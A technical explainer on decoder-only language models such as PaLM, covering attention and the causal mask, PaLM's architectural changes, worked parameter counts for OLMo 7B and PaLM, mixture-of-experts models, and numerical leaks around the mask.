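# Decoder-Only Language Models such as PaLM: the Causal Mask, What It Implies, and What Parameter Count Buys

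## Tokens, layers and attention

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Software around the network picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this to produce an essay or a computer program. Most such models are decoder-only transformers, including OpenAI's GPT series and PaLM, which Google presented in 2022 and which has 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A team at Google published the transformer in 2017 as a network design for machine translation, with two halves called the encoder and the decoder. Decoder-only models keep just the decoder, in which the computation at each position in the text can use only that position and the ones before it.

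### Predicting one token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Decoder-Only Transformers*, Wolfe's newsletter guide to the design, gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 300,000 entries. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." This sentence is 36 tokens if it is split into characters, which makes for very long sequences. Splitting it into words gives only seven, but then the vocabulary has to be enormous and the model can't handle a word missing from it. A vocabulary of common whole words, pieces such as "ing" and "pre", and single characters avoids both problems. In English most tokens are close to whole words. Other languages need more tokens per word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky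 and Martin (2026), the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy takes 27 tokens.

The same textbook shows the prediction loop on the words "So long and thanks for". These are five tokens, each with a position, which is its place in the sequence counted from the left. For the sixth position, the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. The software may take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to these probabilities. If it takes *all*, the model then receives six tokens and computes new probabilities, in which *the* has 0.77. The loop ends when the model produces a special end-of-response token.

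Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a longer continuation. Here "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general the model treats the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

After the first turn of the loop, the model's input includes text it produced itself. This makes a chain of thought possible, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning as tokens before its answer.

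Training uses the same task. The training program feeds the network real text and compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the example, the penalty is −ln 0.44, about 0.82, if the text continued with *all*, and −ln 0.08, about 2.53, if it continued with *that*. The program then shifts every number in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

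Parameters are the numbers in the network that training sets and that stay fixed during use. The network uses them to compute intermediate results, which change from one text to the next and are discarded when the conversation ends. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size and is often part of its name. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters. Jurafsky and Martin give the current range as under a billion to many trillions.

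### From tokens to hidden states

The network first turns each token of "So long and thanks for" into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. It stores the embeddings in a table with one numbered row per vocabulary entry. In the made-up vocabulary of an earlier draft of the textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), *thanks* is entry 5 and *for* is entry 4,000, so the network fetches rows 5 and 4,000. In the 2017 transformer, each embedding had 512 numbers. The English–German version had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, so the table alone held about 19 million parameters.

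The embedding of *for* is the same at every position, and attention by itself does not account for order. To use Wolfe's example, the network could not otherwise tell "I have to read this book" from "I have this book to read". The 2017 design therefore adds a second list of 512 numbers to each embedding, and this list depends only on the position. Many later models incorporate position in the attention step instead.

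The result is the first hidden state. A hidden state is the list of numbers the network holds for one position at one layer. Our text has five positions, so the network holds five hidden states at every layer, and their length is the same in all layers. The stacked layers all have the same structure, but each has its own parameters. The 2017 model had six layers in each half, and the largest GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one position to another, and the feed-forward part processes each position by itself.

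### Attention

Pronouns illustrate why a language model needs attention. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", *it* refers to the chicken, but if the last word is *wide*, *it* refers to the road. The embedding of *it* is the same in both sentences, so a hidden state that reflects what *it* refers to has to include information from other positions. Attention computes how much to take from each position.

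For every position the network derives three shorter lists of numbers from the hidden state by multiplying it with three parameter matrices, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$. They are the query, the key and the value. The query represents the position as the one that is gathering information. The key represents a position as a possible source, and the value is the content that a source supplies. The network compares the query of one position with the key of another by a dot product: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A large sum means a good match. With $q_t$ for the query at position $t$, and $k_s$ and $v_s$ for the key and value at position $s$, the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is

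$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_u \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key lists and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions $u$ in the text. The output for position $t$ is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight: $\sum_s \alpha_{t,s} v_s$.

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so even a poorly matching position gets some weight. Suppose the scores of one query against three positions, after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

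Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write the computation for all positions at once. They stack the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ is a square table of scores with one row and one column per position, 5 by 5 for our text. *Attention Is All You Need* divides these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep them from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with $d_k = 64$ a typical score is around 8 in size. The paper suggests that scores this large would make the softmax put nearly all the weight on one position, and training would then barely change the parameters. Dividing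 by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings the standard deviation back to 1.

A single round of attention yields one weighted average, which is a crude way to gather several kinds of information at once. Each layer therefore runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices. One head may link a pronoun to its noun while another links a verb to its object. The 2017 model had eight heads, each producing a list of 64 numbers. The network joins the eight lists into one list of 512 numbers and multiplies it by another parameter matrix.

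These formulas treat earlier and later positions alike, so the position of *long* can draw on *thanks*, two places later, as easily as on *So*. This is bidirectional attention, in which every position can attend to every other. A decoder adds one restriction, the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

### The feed-forward part and the running sum

After attention each hidden state goes alone through a small network of two matrix multiplications:

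$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In the 2017 model, the first multiplication expands the 512 numbers to 2,048. The maximum then sets the negative ones to zero, and the second multiplication brings the list back to 512. Within a layer, every position uses the same $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$.

In such a layer, each of the eight heads has three 512-by-64 matrices. Together with the matrix that recombines the heads' outputs, these contain about 1.05 million parameters. The feed-forward part has about 2.1 million, twice as many, although it moves no information between positions. The layer applies the same 3.1 million or so parameters whether the text has five tokens or five hundred.

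Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes a change, and the network adds the change to what was there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for one position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The state at the top of the stack is thus the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added on the way up. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, keeps the numbers in a workable range. The 2017 model applied it after each addition, and most current models apply it to the input of each part.)

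At the position of *for*, the sum starts out as a representation of the word *for*. Jurafsky and Martin observe that by the last layers it mostly represents the token that is likely to come next, because the model is trained to predict that token from the final layer's output. To produce probabilities, the network multiplies the last hidden state by one more matrix, which gives a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into numbers that sum to one. Many models reuse the embedding table as this matrix. The score of *all* is then the dot product of the final state at *for* with the embedding of *all*, and a good match between them gives *all* its probability of 0.44.

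A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers in order. It produces a set of next-token probabilities at every position. Training uses all of these sets, so a text of five tokens gives five predictions to train on, while generation needs only the set at the last position.

### Encoder and decoder

The 2017 transformer translated between languages, for example from English to German. Its encoder processed the English sentence with bidirectional attention, since the whole sentence was available from the start, and output one list of numbers per token. (Some descriptions, such as the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), mention a single fixed-length vector, which fits older translation networks better.) Its decoder wrote the German sentence token by token. Each decoder layer had three parts, one more than an encoder layer. The first was self-attention over the German text so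 far, under the causal mask. The second was an attention step that took its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output, which let the decoder use information from the English sentence. The third was a feed-forward network.

GPT and PaLM use only the decoder half of the transformer. Without an encoder, they don't need the middle step that reads its output, so each model is a single stack of layers with masked attention and a feed-forward part. PaLM changes some details of the layer, but Wolfe counts it as a variant of the same architecture. Claude, Llama and Mistral are also decoders. BERT, a Google model from 2018, uses only the encoder.

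The name "decoder" is left over from encoder-decoder models, since decoder-only models have no encoded input to decode. Without the middle step, cross-attention, a decoder layer has the same two parts as an encoder layer. Phuong and Hutter name attention masking as the main architectural difference between GPT and BERT.

The causal mask prevents each position from drawing on later ones. In the chicken sentence, the hidden state at *it* can no longer take anything from *tired* in any layer, and it is not obvious how much a model loses by that. It is also not obvious what kind of processing results. Phuong and Hutter describe transformers as deep feed-forward networks, in which information runs one way from input to output, but a model that is generating text takes its own earlier output as input at every step, which is closer to what people usually mean by recurrent. The 2017 model had tens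 of millions of parameters and PaLM has 540 billion, in layers of much the same kind, and experiments are needed to show what the additional parameters contribute.

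## How PaLM was built and where its parameters sit

Google announced PaLM, the Pathways Language Model, in April 2022. Google's *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) gives its three sizes as 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The name without a number usually refers to the largest. Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), describes it as a dense decoder-only transformer. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a sparse or mixture-of-experts model uses only some. At least one survey mistakenly calls PaLM sparse, but a dense network with PaLM's dimensions already accounts for all 540 billion parameters.

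Google trained the largest version on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, its own processors, in two clusters called pods. According to Narang and Chowdhery, training ran at 57.8% of the chips' theoretical speed, then the highest figure for a language model of that scale. At two bytes per parameter the model takes up about 1.08 terabytes, and one chip has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, so the parameters alone fill more than thirty chips. Because the model is split across chips, they have to exchange intermediate results in every layer. Some of PaLM's departures from the 2017 transformer reduce this traffic, and others save memory.

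### Seven departures from the 2017 design

The catalogue *Transformer models* lists seven changes: SwiGLU activation, parallel layers, multi-query attention, rotary position embeddings, shared input and output embeddings, no bias terms, and a vocabulary of 256,000 entries.

SwiGLU changes the feed-forward part. It replaces the cut-off at zero in the 2017 version and uses three matrices instead of two:

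$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW_1) \odot xV\big)\,W_2, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $W_1$ and $V$ each expand the hidden state to a longer list. Swish is a smooth relative of the cut-off at zero that turns 2 into about 1.76 and −2 into about −0.24. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so one list acts as a gate on the other. Where the gate is close to zero, the matching entry contributes little. The case for SwiGLU is mainly empirical. In *Command A*, its report on the 111-billion-parameter model of that name, Cohere (2025) justifies the choice only by better performance than other activation functions.

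In the usual layer, attention runs first and the feed-forward part works on its result. PaLM computes both from the same input and adds both changes to the running sum at once:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(h_{\ell-1})) + \text{FFN}(\text{LN}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

where LN is layer normalisation. The feed-forward part of a layer therefore cannot use what attention has gathered in that same layer, and has to wait for the next one. In return the software can merge several matrix multiplications into larger ones, which run more efficiently, and it saves one of two rounds of communication between chips in each layer. Pope and colleagues tested a version of PaLM 540B with the ordinary order on 64 chips, generating 512 texts at a time, and each step took 14% longer. The difference shrank when the model was processing a prompt. The parallel form seems to cost little in quality, since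 Cohere found equivalent performance with it.

Multi-query attention saves memory during generation. Each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier positions, which the software stores in a key-value cache and reuses at every step. In ordinary attention every head has its own keys and values, so the cache for PaLM's 48 heads would hold 48 keys and 48 values per position in each layer. In multi-query attention the heads keep separate queries but share one key and one value, which makes the cache 48 times smaller. For a model about PaLM's size, with more than 500 billion parameters and ordinary attention, Pope and colleagues estimate that the cache for 512 texts of 2,048 tokens would take 3 terabytes, three times the size of the parameters.

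They also built a variant of PaLM 540B with ordinary attention and heads half the size, which kept the number of attention parameters about the same. They then calculated how long texts could get before the cache outgrew its share of memory on 64 chips. With 512 texts at a time, the limit was 330 tokens per text for the variant and 10,700 for multi-query attention. The higher limit came from giving each chip the cache of different texts. When they split the work by attention head, as is usual, every chip needed its own copy of the shared keys and values, and the limit for multi-query attention was only 165 tokens, worse than ordinary attention. For short texts, multi-query attention made little difference to speed, because the feed-forward part takes almost all the time.

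PaLM represents word order with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE rotates the queries and keys inside the attention step by an angle that grows with position, and leaves the token embeddings unchanged. Suppose a query and a key are both the pair (1, 0) and the angle grows by 30 degrees per position. At positions 5 and 3, the network rotates them by 150 and 90 degrees, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 105 and 103, the angle between them is again 60 degrees, so the dot product is the same. For a given query and key, the dot product therefore depends on how far apart the two tokens are, not on where they are in the text. Real queries and keys consist of many such pairs, each rotating at its own rate. These rates are fixed, so RoPE has no parameters.

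PaLM uses the same embedding table to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token. The table in PaLM 540B has 256,000 entries of 18,432 numbers each, so a separate output table would have added 4.7 billion parameters. Cohere also shares the table in Command A to save memory, and found no loss in performance in its tests.

Bias terms are the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ that the feed-forward part of the 2017 Transformer adds after each multiplication. PaLM has none in its feed-forward or attention layers. They would have added only about 23 million parameters to the 540B model, so saving parameters cannot be the reason. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues followed PaLM and Meta's LLaMA in leaving them out of the open model OLMo, to make training more stable (*Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, 2024). Cohere gives the same reason.

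The vocabulary preserves all white space, which matters for code, where indentation can carry meaning. It splits characters it lacks into bytes, so the model can represent any text. It also gives every digit its own token, so 2048 becomes four tokens. Narang and Chowdhery suspected that splitting numbers into digits helped PaLM with arithmetic, though they reported no test that isolates the effect.

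### Counting the parameters of a layer

A matrix that turns a list of $a$ numbers into a list of $b$ numbers has $a \times b$ entries, and each entry is a parameter. Let $d$ be the width of the model, meaning the length of its hidden states. In ordinary attention the heads together produce queries of total length $d$, and the same goes for keys and values. That gives three matrices of $d \times d$. The matrix that recombines the heads' outputs is also $d \times d$, so attention costs

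$$4d^2$$

In multi-query attention the query matrix and the recombining matrix keep their size. With $h$ heads, each head has length $d/h$, and the model needs only one key and one value of that length. The key and value matrices therefore shrink to $d \times d/h$ each:

$$2d^2 + \frac{2d^2}{h}$$

For 16 heads this is $2.125\,d^2$, little more than half the ordinary cost.

An ungated feed-forward part with inner width $f$ has one matrix of $d \times f$ and one of $f \times d$, which makes $2df$. The gated version has a second expanding matrix and costs

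$$3df$$

The 2017 model set $f = 4d$, so its feed-forward part had $8d^2$ weights. Adding a gate at the same inner width raises this to $12d^2$. Many designers therefore reduce $f$ to about $\tfrac{8}{3}d$, which brings the count back to $8d^2$.

OLMo 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good case for a full sum because its makers published every dimension. Groeneveld and colleagues give a width of 4,096, 32 layers, ordinary attention, a gated feed-forward part with an inner width of 11,008 and an embedding table with 50,304 rows. (One table in the paper has the width as 4,086. This must be a misprint, since 32 heads cannot divide it evenly.) The inner width is $\tfrac{8}{3} \times 4{,}096$ rounded up to a multiple of 128, which suits the hardware. Each layer then has

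$$4 \times 4{,}096^2 = 67{,}108{,}864 \quad \text{parameters in attention}$$
$$3 \times 4{,}096 \times 11{,}008 = 135{,}266{,}304 \quad \text{in the feed-forward part}$$

Each layer of OLMo 7B has 202,375,168 parameters, so its 32 layers have 6,476,005,376. The model has separate input and output embedding tables, each 50,304 × 4,096, which add 412,090,368. It has no biases, and its layer normalisation has no parameters. The total is 6,888,095,744, or 6.89 billion, rounded to 7 in the model's name.

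For PaLM 540B, Pope and colleagues list 118 layers, a width of 18,432, an inner width of 73,728 and 48 heads of length 256. The heads together span 12,288 numbers, less than the width, so the formula above does not apply directly. The query matrix and the recombining matrix have 18,432 × 12,288 entries each, and the key and value matrices have 18,432 × 256 each, which gives 462 million attention parameters per layer. The feed-forward part of each layer has 3 × 18,432 × 73,728, or 4.08 billion. The 118 layers come to 535.6 billion, and the shared embedding table adds 4.7 billion, for a total of 540.4 billion.

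Pope and colleagues provide a further check on these matrices. For some speed tests, they raised the number of heads from 48 to 64, because 64 heads divide more evenly among the chips. They report that this added 18 billion parameters, close to the 17.8 billion calculated by the same arithmetic for sixteen extra heads.

Groeneveld and colleagues also describe PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version. This PaLM model has the same width and number of layers as OLMo 7B, with 16 heads, a feed-forward inner width four times the model width, and a shared embedding table.

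| | OLMo 7B | PaLM 8B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width $d$ | 4,096 | 4,096 | 18,432 |
| Inner width $f$ | 11,008 | 16,384 | 73,728 |
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 118 |
| Attention | 2.15 billion (31%) | 1.14 billion (13%) | 54.6 billion (10%) |
| Feed-forward | 4.33 billion (63%) | 6.44 billion (75%) | 481.1 billion (89%) |
| Embeddings | 0.41 billion (6%) | 1.05 billion (12%) | 4.7 billion (1%) |
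| Total | 6.89 billion | 8.63 billion | 540.4 billion |

Almost nine tenths of PaLM 540B's parameters are in the feed-forward layers, because multi-query attention makes the attention matrices smaller and Google kept $f = 4d$ after adding the gate. The gate adds a third feed-forward matrix, which accounts for 160 billion parameters. Without it, the model would have had about 380 billion.

The largest PaLM is 4.5 times as wide as the smallest and has 3.7 times as many layers. A layer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, so each layer is about 19 times as large. The embedding table grows only in proportion to the width, so its share of the parameters falls from an eighth in the smallest model to a hundredth in the largest.

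### The causal mask has no parameters

The causal mask adds no parameters. The network computes attention scores afresh for every text, as products of queries and keys, and the mask discards each score that links a position to a later one. Which scores to discard depends only on the order of the positions, so training has nothing to adjust in the mask.

Anthony, Hatef and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware*, go through every matrix multiplication in a decoder-only transformer of the GPT-2 type. For a model of width $h$ with $L$ layers, a vocabulary of $v$ entries and a maximum text length of $s$, they give the number of parameters as

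$$P = 12h^2L + 13hL + (v+s)h$$

The $12h^2$ is the $4d^2$ of ordinary attention plus the $8d^2$ of an ungated feed-forward part. The $13hL$ covers biases and layer normalisation, and the last term covers the token and position tables. Computing the scores and averaging the values take two more multiplications, but these combine numbers the network has already computed, so they add nothing to $P$. The formula works well for large models of this kind. For Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from NVIDIA and Microsoft with 105 layers and a width of 20,480, the $12h^2L$ term alone gives 528 billion of the 530 billion parameters.

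Removing the causal mask from OLMo 7B would not change the shape of any matrix, so the model would still have 6,888,095,744 parameters. An encoder and a decoder-only model with the same dimensions therefore have the same number of parameters. Training without the mask would produce different parameter values, because the network could use later tokens.

### What later models kept and replaced

Command A kept most of PaLM's design choices. Cohere reports that the model uses SwiGLU, parallel layers and shared embeddings, has no biases, and applies RoPE in three quarters of its layers. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, Raschka describes RoPE as having replaced older position embeddings and SwiGLU as having replaced older activation functions. Parallel layers have spread less, and of the five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that Groeneveld and colleagues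 compare, only PaLM and Falcon use them. Large vocabularies are now common. NVIDIA lists 248,320 entries for Qwen3.5, a February 2026 model, while OLMo had about 50,000.

Multi-query attention gave way to a compromise. In grouped-query attention, the heads form groups, and each group shares one key and one value. With $g$ groups the cost becomes

$$2d^2 + 2d^2\,\frac{g}{h}$$

Setting $g = h$ gives ordinary attention, and $g = 1$ gives the attention PaLM uses. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with the same width, number of layers and inner width as OLMo 7B, with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Its attention therefore has $2.5d^2$ parameters per layer where OLMo's has $4d^2$, which saves about 0.8 billion parameters over 32 layers. The model is still larger than OLMo, at 7.39 billion parameters. Its attention and feed-forward matrices account for 5.67 billion, and the rest are presumably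 mostly in the embeddings.

The other common replacement is the sliding window, which tightens the causal mask so that each position can attend only to itself and a fixed number of positions just before it. The layer's cache can then drop everything older. A few layers with full attention still carry information over long distances. Command A has three sliding-window layers for every full one, and the full ones have no position embeddings. *ZGCM-1* goes further, with a window of 128 tokens in 27 of its 32 layers. Like the causal mask, the window changes which scores count but not the number of parameters.

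These choices are common, but there is no standard design. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, reviewed 59 model releases from 14 families and found that attention designs were becoming more varied. Some recent models combine ordinary attention with layers that compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size, and others attend to only some earlier positions.

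### Mixture-of-experts models

The largest change since PaLM has been to the feed-forward networks, which hold most of PaLM's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer of a dense model with many, called experts. A small extra matrix, the router, scores the experts from the hidden state at each position. The model runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, with weights that depend on the scores. The next token may go to different experts. The router learns how to divide tokens among the experts during training, rather than following a preset division by subject.

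A mixture-of-experts model has a total parameter count, which covers everything it stores, and an active count, which covers only the parameters it uses for a single token. Suppose OLMo 7B had 16 experts in each layer, each as large as its current feed-forward part, and used two of them per token. Its feed-forward parameters would rise from 4.33 to 69.3 billion, and attention and embeddings would bring the total to 71.8 billion. Only 11.2 billion of these would be active. The router would add about two million parameters.

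Memory depends on the total parameter count, because the next token may need any expert, while the amount of arithmetic depends on the active count. Pope and colleagues count two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, leaving out the comparatively few operations needed for the attention scores. For PaLM 540B, this comes to 1.08 trillion operations per token.

Marin, an open model from November 2026, has almost as many parameters as PaLM. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 535 billion, of which about 23 billion are active. Each token goes through 8 of 384 experts and two further experts that always run, so Marin does less than a twentieth of PaLM's arithmetic per token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar ratio, with 400 billion total parameters and 13 billion active. The models built on Kimi K3, among the largest in Raschka's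 gallery, have 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active. Kimi K3 thus has about five times as many total parameters as PaLM but only about a fifth as many active ones. Any comparison of PaLM with newer models therefore needs to specify whether it uses total or active parameters.

Dense models are still being released, but they are now the smaller ones. The largest dense model that Raschka lists for September to November 2026 has 33 billion parameters. For a few models in the same gallery, even the active parameter count understates the arithmetic per token, because they run some layers more than once. Inkling 2 Mini sends each token through its middle 12 layers three times, with the same parameters each time. It has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active, but it does as much arithmetic per token as a model that uses 5.4 billion parameters once each.

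## The causal mask and how it works

PaLM and OLMo both apply the causal mask just before the softmax in each attention layer by overwriting the scores that link a position to later ones.

### Minus infinity before the softmax

The mask is a table $M$ with the same shape as the table of scores, one row and one column per position. In the row of position $t$ it has a 0 for every position that $t$ may draw on and minus infinity for every later one:

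$$M_{t,s} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le t \\ -\infty & \text{if } s > t \end{cases}$$

The software adds this table to the scores:

$$\text{MaskedAttention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Adding 0 leaves a score unchanged. Adding minus infinity makes the score's exponential zero, so the later position gets a weight of exactly zero and contributes nothing to the sum that the softmax divides by.

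Suppose a model computes attention at the third token, *and*, in the text "So long and thanks", and the scores of the four tokens after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ are 2, 1, 0 and 3.

| | So | long | and | thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Weight without the mask | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Score plus mask | 2 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Weight with the mask | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |

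Without the mask, *thanks* gets 64% of the weight, because its exponential is 20.09 out of a total of 31.19. With the mask, the first three tokens share all the weight, as in the earlier softmax example with scores of 2, 1 and 0. They would have the same weights if the text had ended at *and*. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) uses this property to define masked attention, whose output at position $t$ is what unmasked attention would compute there from the first $t$ tokens alone.

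The mask has to go inside the softmax. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, warns against computing the weights and then setting the later ones to zero. In the example this would leave weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, which still depend on *thanks* because its score is part of the sum in the denominator. If *thanks* had scored 0 instead of 3, they would be 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08. Replacing the later scores with 0 does not work either, because the exponential of 0 is 1 and *thanks* would keep a weight of 0.08. Many programs replace them with a very large negative number such as $-10^9$, whose exponential the computer rounds to zero.

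### Why later tokens have no influence

The formula shows that *and* receives no information directly from *thanks* in any one layer. Nor can information reach it indirectly, by passing from *thanks* to some other position in one layer and from there to *and* in the next. This follows from a result that can be proved by induction over the layers: after every layer, the hidden state at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$.

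Before the first layer, the hidden state at position $t$ is the embedding of token $t$, plus, in some models, a vector that depends only on $t$. It doesn't depend on any later token, so the claim holds at the start.

Now suppose the claim holds after layer $\ell - 1$, so the hidden state at each position $s$ depends only on tokens 1 to $s$. In layer $\ell$, the network computes the query at $t$ from the hidden state at $t$, and the key and value at each position $s$ from the hidden state at $s$. Masked attention at $t$ uses only the keys and values with $s \le t$, so its output depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. The feed-forward part, the layer normalisation and the additions work on each position separately, so they bring in nothing from other positions. The claim therefore holds after layer $\ell$ too, and by induction after every layer. The network computes the next-token probabilities at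 $t$ from the final layer's hidden state at $t$, so they don't depend on later tokens either.

Information from *thanks* cannot reach *and* through another position, because *thanks* can pass information only to itself and later positions, none of which *and* can attend to.

The argument doesn't depend on the parameter values, so it holds for untrained networks as well as trained ones. Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, a paper on restricted forms of attention, makes the same point about masks in general. Training cannot open a path that the mask blocks, though it may leave a permitted path unused.

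We can test the causal mask by running the network on "So long and thanks for" and then on "So long and thanks to". The hidden states at the first four positions must be identical in every layer. Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026), in *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*, call this property prefix invariance. They recommend keeping the text length fixed, as here, because a different length can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding.

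As a side effect, the mask also gives the model information about word order, which attention by itself ignores. Under the mask, *book* attends to six tokens in "I have to read this book" and to four in "I have this book to read", counting itself, so its hidden states differ even without position embeddings. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) attributes a bias towards early tokens to the mask. Early tokens influence later ones both directly and through the tokens in between, and the paper proves that, as depth increases, the context of every token converges towards the first token of the text.

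### Leaks around the mask

The proof assumes that everything except attention processes each position separately, but some designs break this assumption. The usual mixture-of-experts layer satisfies it because the router picks a token's experts from that token's hidden state alone. In some models, each expert instead processes the tokens that score highest for it, so whether an early token gets an expert depends on how later tokens score. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) points out that a model trained this way learns to rely on information that will be missing when it generates text.

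*Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) ran into the same problem with a design that sends only the highest-scoring tokens of a text through a layer and lets the others skip it. One of its remedies is an extra training penalty that pushes the router's output above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the rest. During generation, the software can then decide whether a token skips the layer from the router's output for that token alone.

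Patel and colleagues found a less obvious leak in the arithmetic. The MXFP8 number format speeds up attention on recent NVIDIA chips by storing numbers in eight bits, with one scale factor for every group of 32. In the step that averages the values, each group holds the same entry at 32 consecutive positions, and the largest number in the group sets the scale. A large number at a later position therefore makes the scale coarser for the earlier ones.

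In one worked example, with positions counted from zero, position 47 attends to position 32, where one entry of the value is $2^{-20}$. Changing the corresponding entry at position 55 from 0 to 1 makes the entry at position 32 round to zero. The output at position 47 therefore changes, even though its attention weight on position 55 is zero throughout.

They then looked for the leak in two released models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. They picked a position in each text, multiplied all values from that position onwards by 1,024, and compared the model's outputs before it with those of an unmodified run. Under NVIDIA's standard MXFP8 attention, the outputs changed at every earlier position that shared a group with the chosen one. With ordinary 16-bit numbers, none changed. This test was deliberately severe, and the effect is small in normal use. When they compared predictions from a full text with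 predictions from only the part up to a given position, the most likely next token differed in 0.4% to 0.5% of cases, against at most 0.06% with 16-bit numbers. Their own version of the attention code computes scales from permitted positions only, and it passed the test with no changed outputs.

### One pass, many training signals

The mask lets a position attend to itself because the position's task is to predict the next token. At *and* in "So long and thanks", the network has to predict *thanks*, so it can use *and* as input. A stricter mask that allowed only earlier positions would also hide later tokens, but the task does not require it.

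During training, the target is the input shifted by one place, so the target at each position is the next token in the text. In an example from *Beyond Language* (2024), the input is a start marker followed by "a teacher and you are a student", and the target is the same text followed by an end marker. Raschka uses the text "the cat sat" to explain why the mask is also needed. Without it, the hidden state at *cat* could incorporate *sat*, and the network could copy that token into its prediction. The training loss would be low, but the network would have learned a shortcut that is useless for generation, when the next token does not exist yet.

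The chain rule of probability turns the penalty for a whole text into a sum. For $n$ input tokens and the one that follows them, it is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Each term needs a prediction from only the first $t$ tokens. By the induction above, a single forward pass over the whole text produces these predictions, one at every position, so $n$ tokens give $n$ training signals. Without the mask, hiding the later tokens would require running the network separately on the first token, the first two, the first three and so on, for a total of $n(n+1)/2$ positions. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the network would process 500,500 positions instead of 1,000.

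The hardware can also work on all these positions at the same time, because the real text is known in advance and the network does not have to finish one prediction before starting the next. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, give this as the reason transformers train more efficiently than recurrent networks, which carry a state from one position to the next and so must process the text in order. According to Vaswani and colleagues, an attention layer needs a constant number of sequential steps, while a recurrent layer needs a number proportional to the length of the text. A simple implementation wastes some work, since for a text of 1,000 tokens it computes all 1,000,000 scores and the mask then discards 499,500 of them.

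### The key-value cache

Generation cannot run in parallel in this way, because each new token depends on the one before. The mask still helps, because appending a token does not change the hidden states at earlier positions. The keys and values computed there remain correct in every layer, so the software can store them in the key-value cache. Under bidirectional attention, every new token would change the hidden states at all earlier positions, and the stored keys and values would be out of date after one step.

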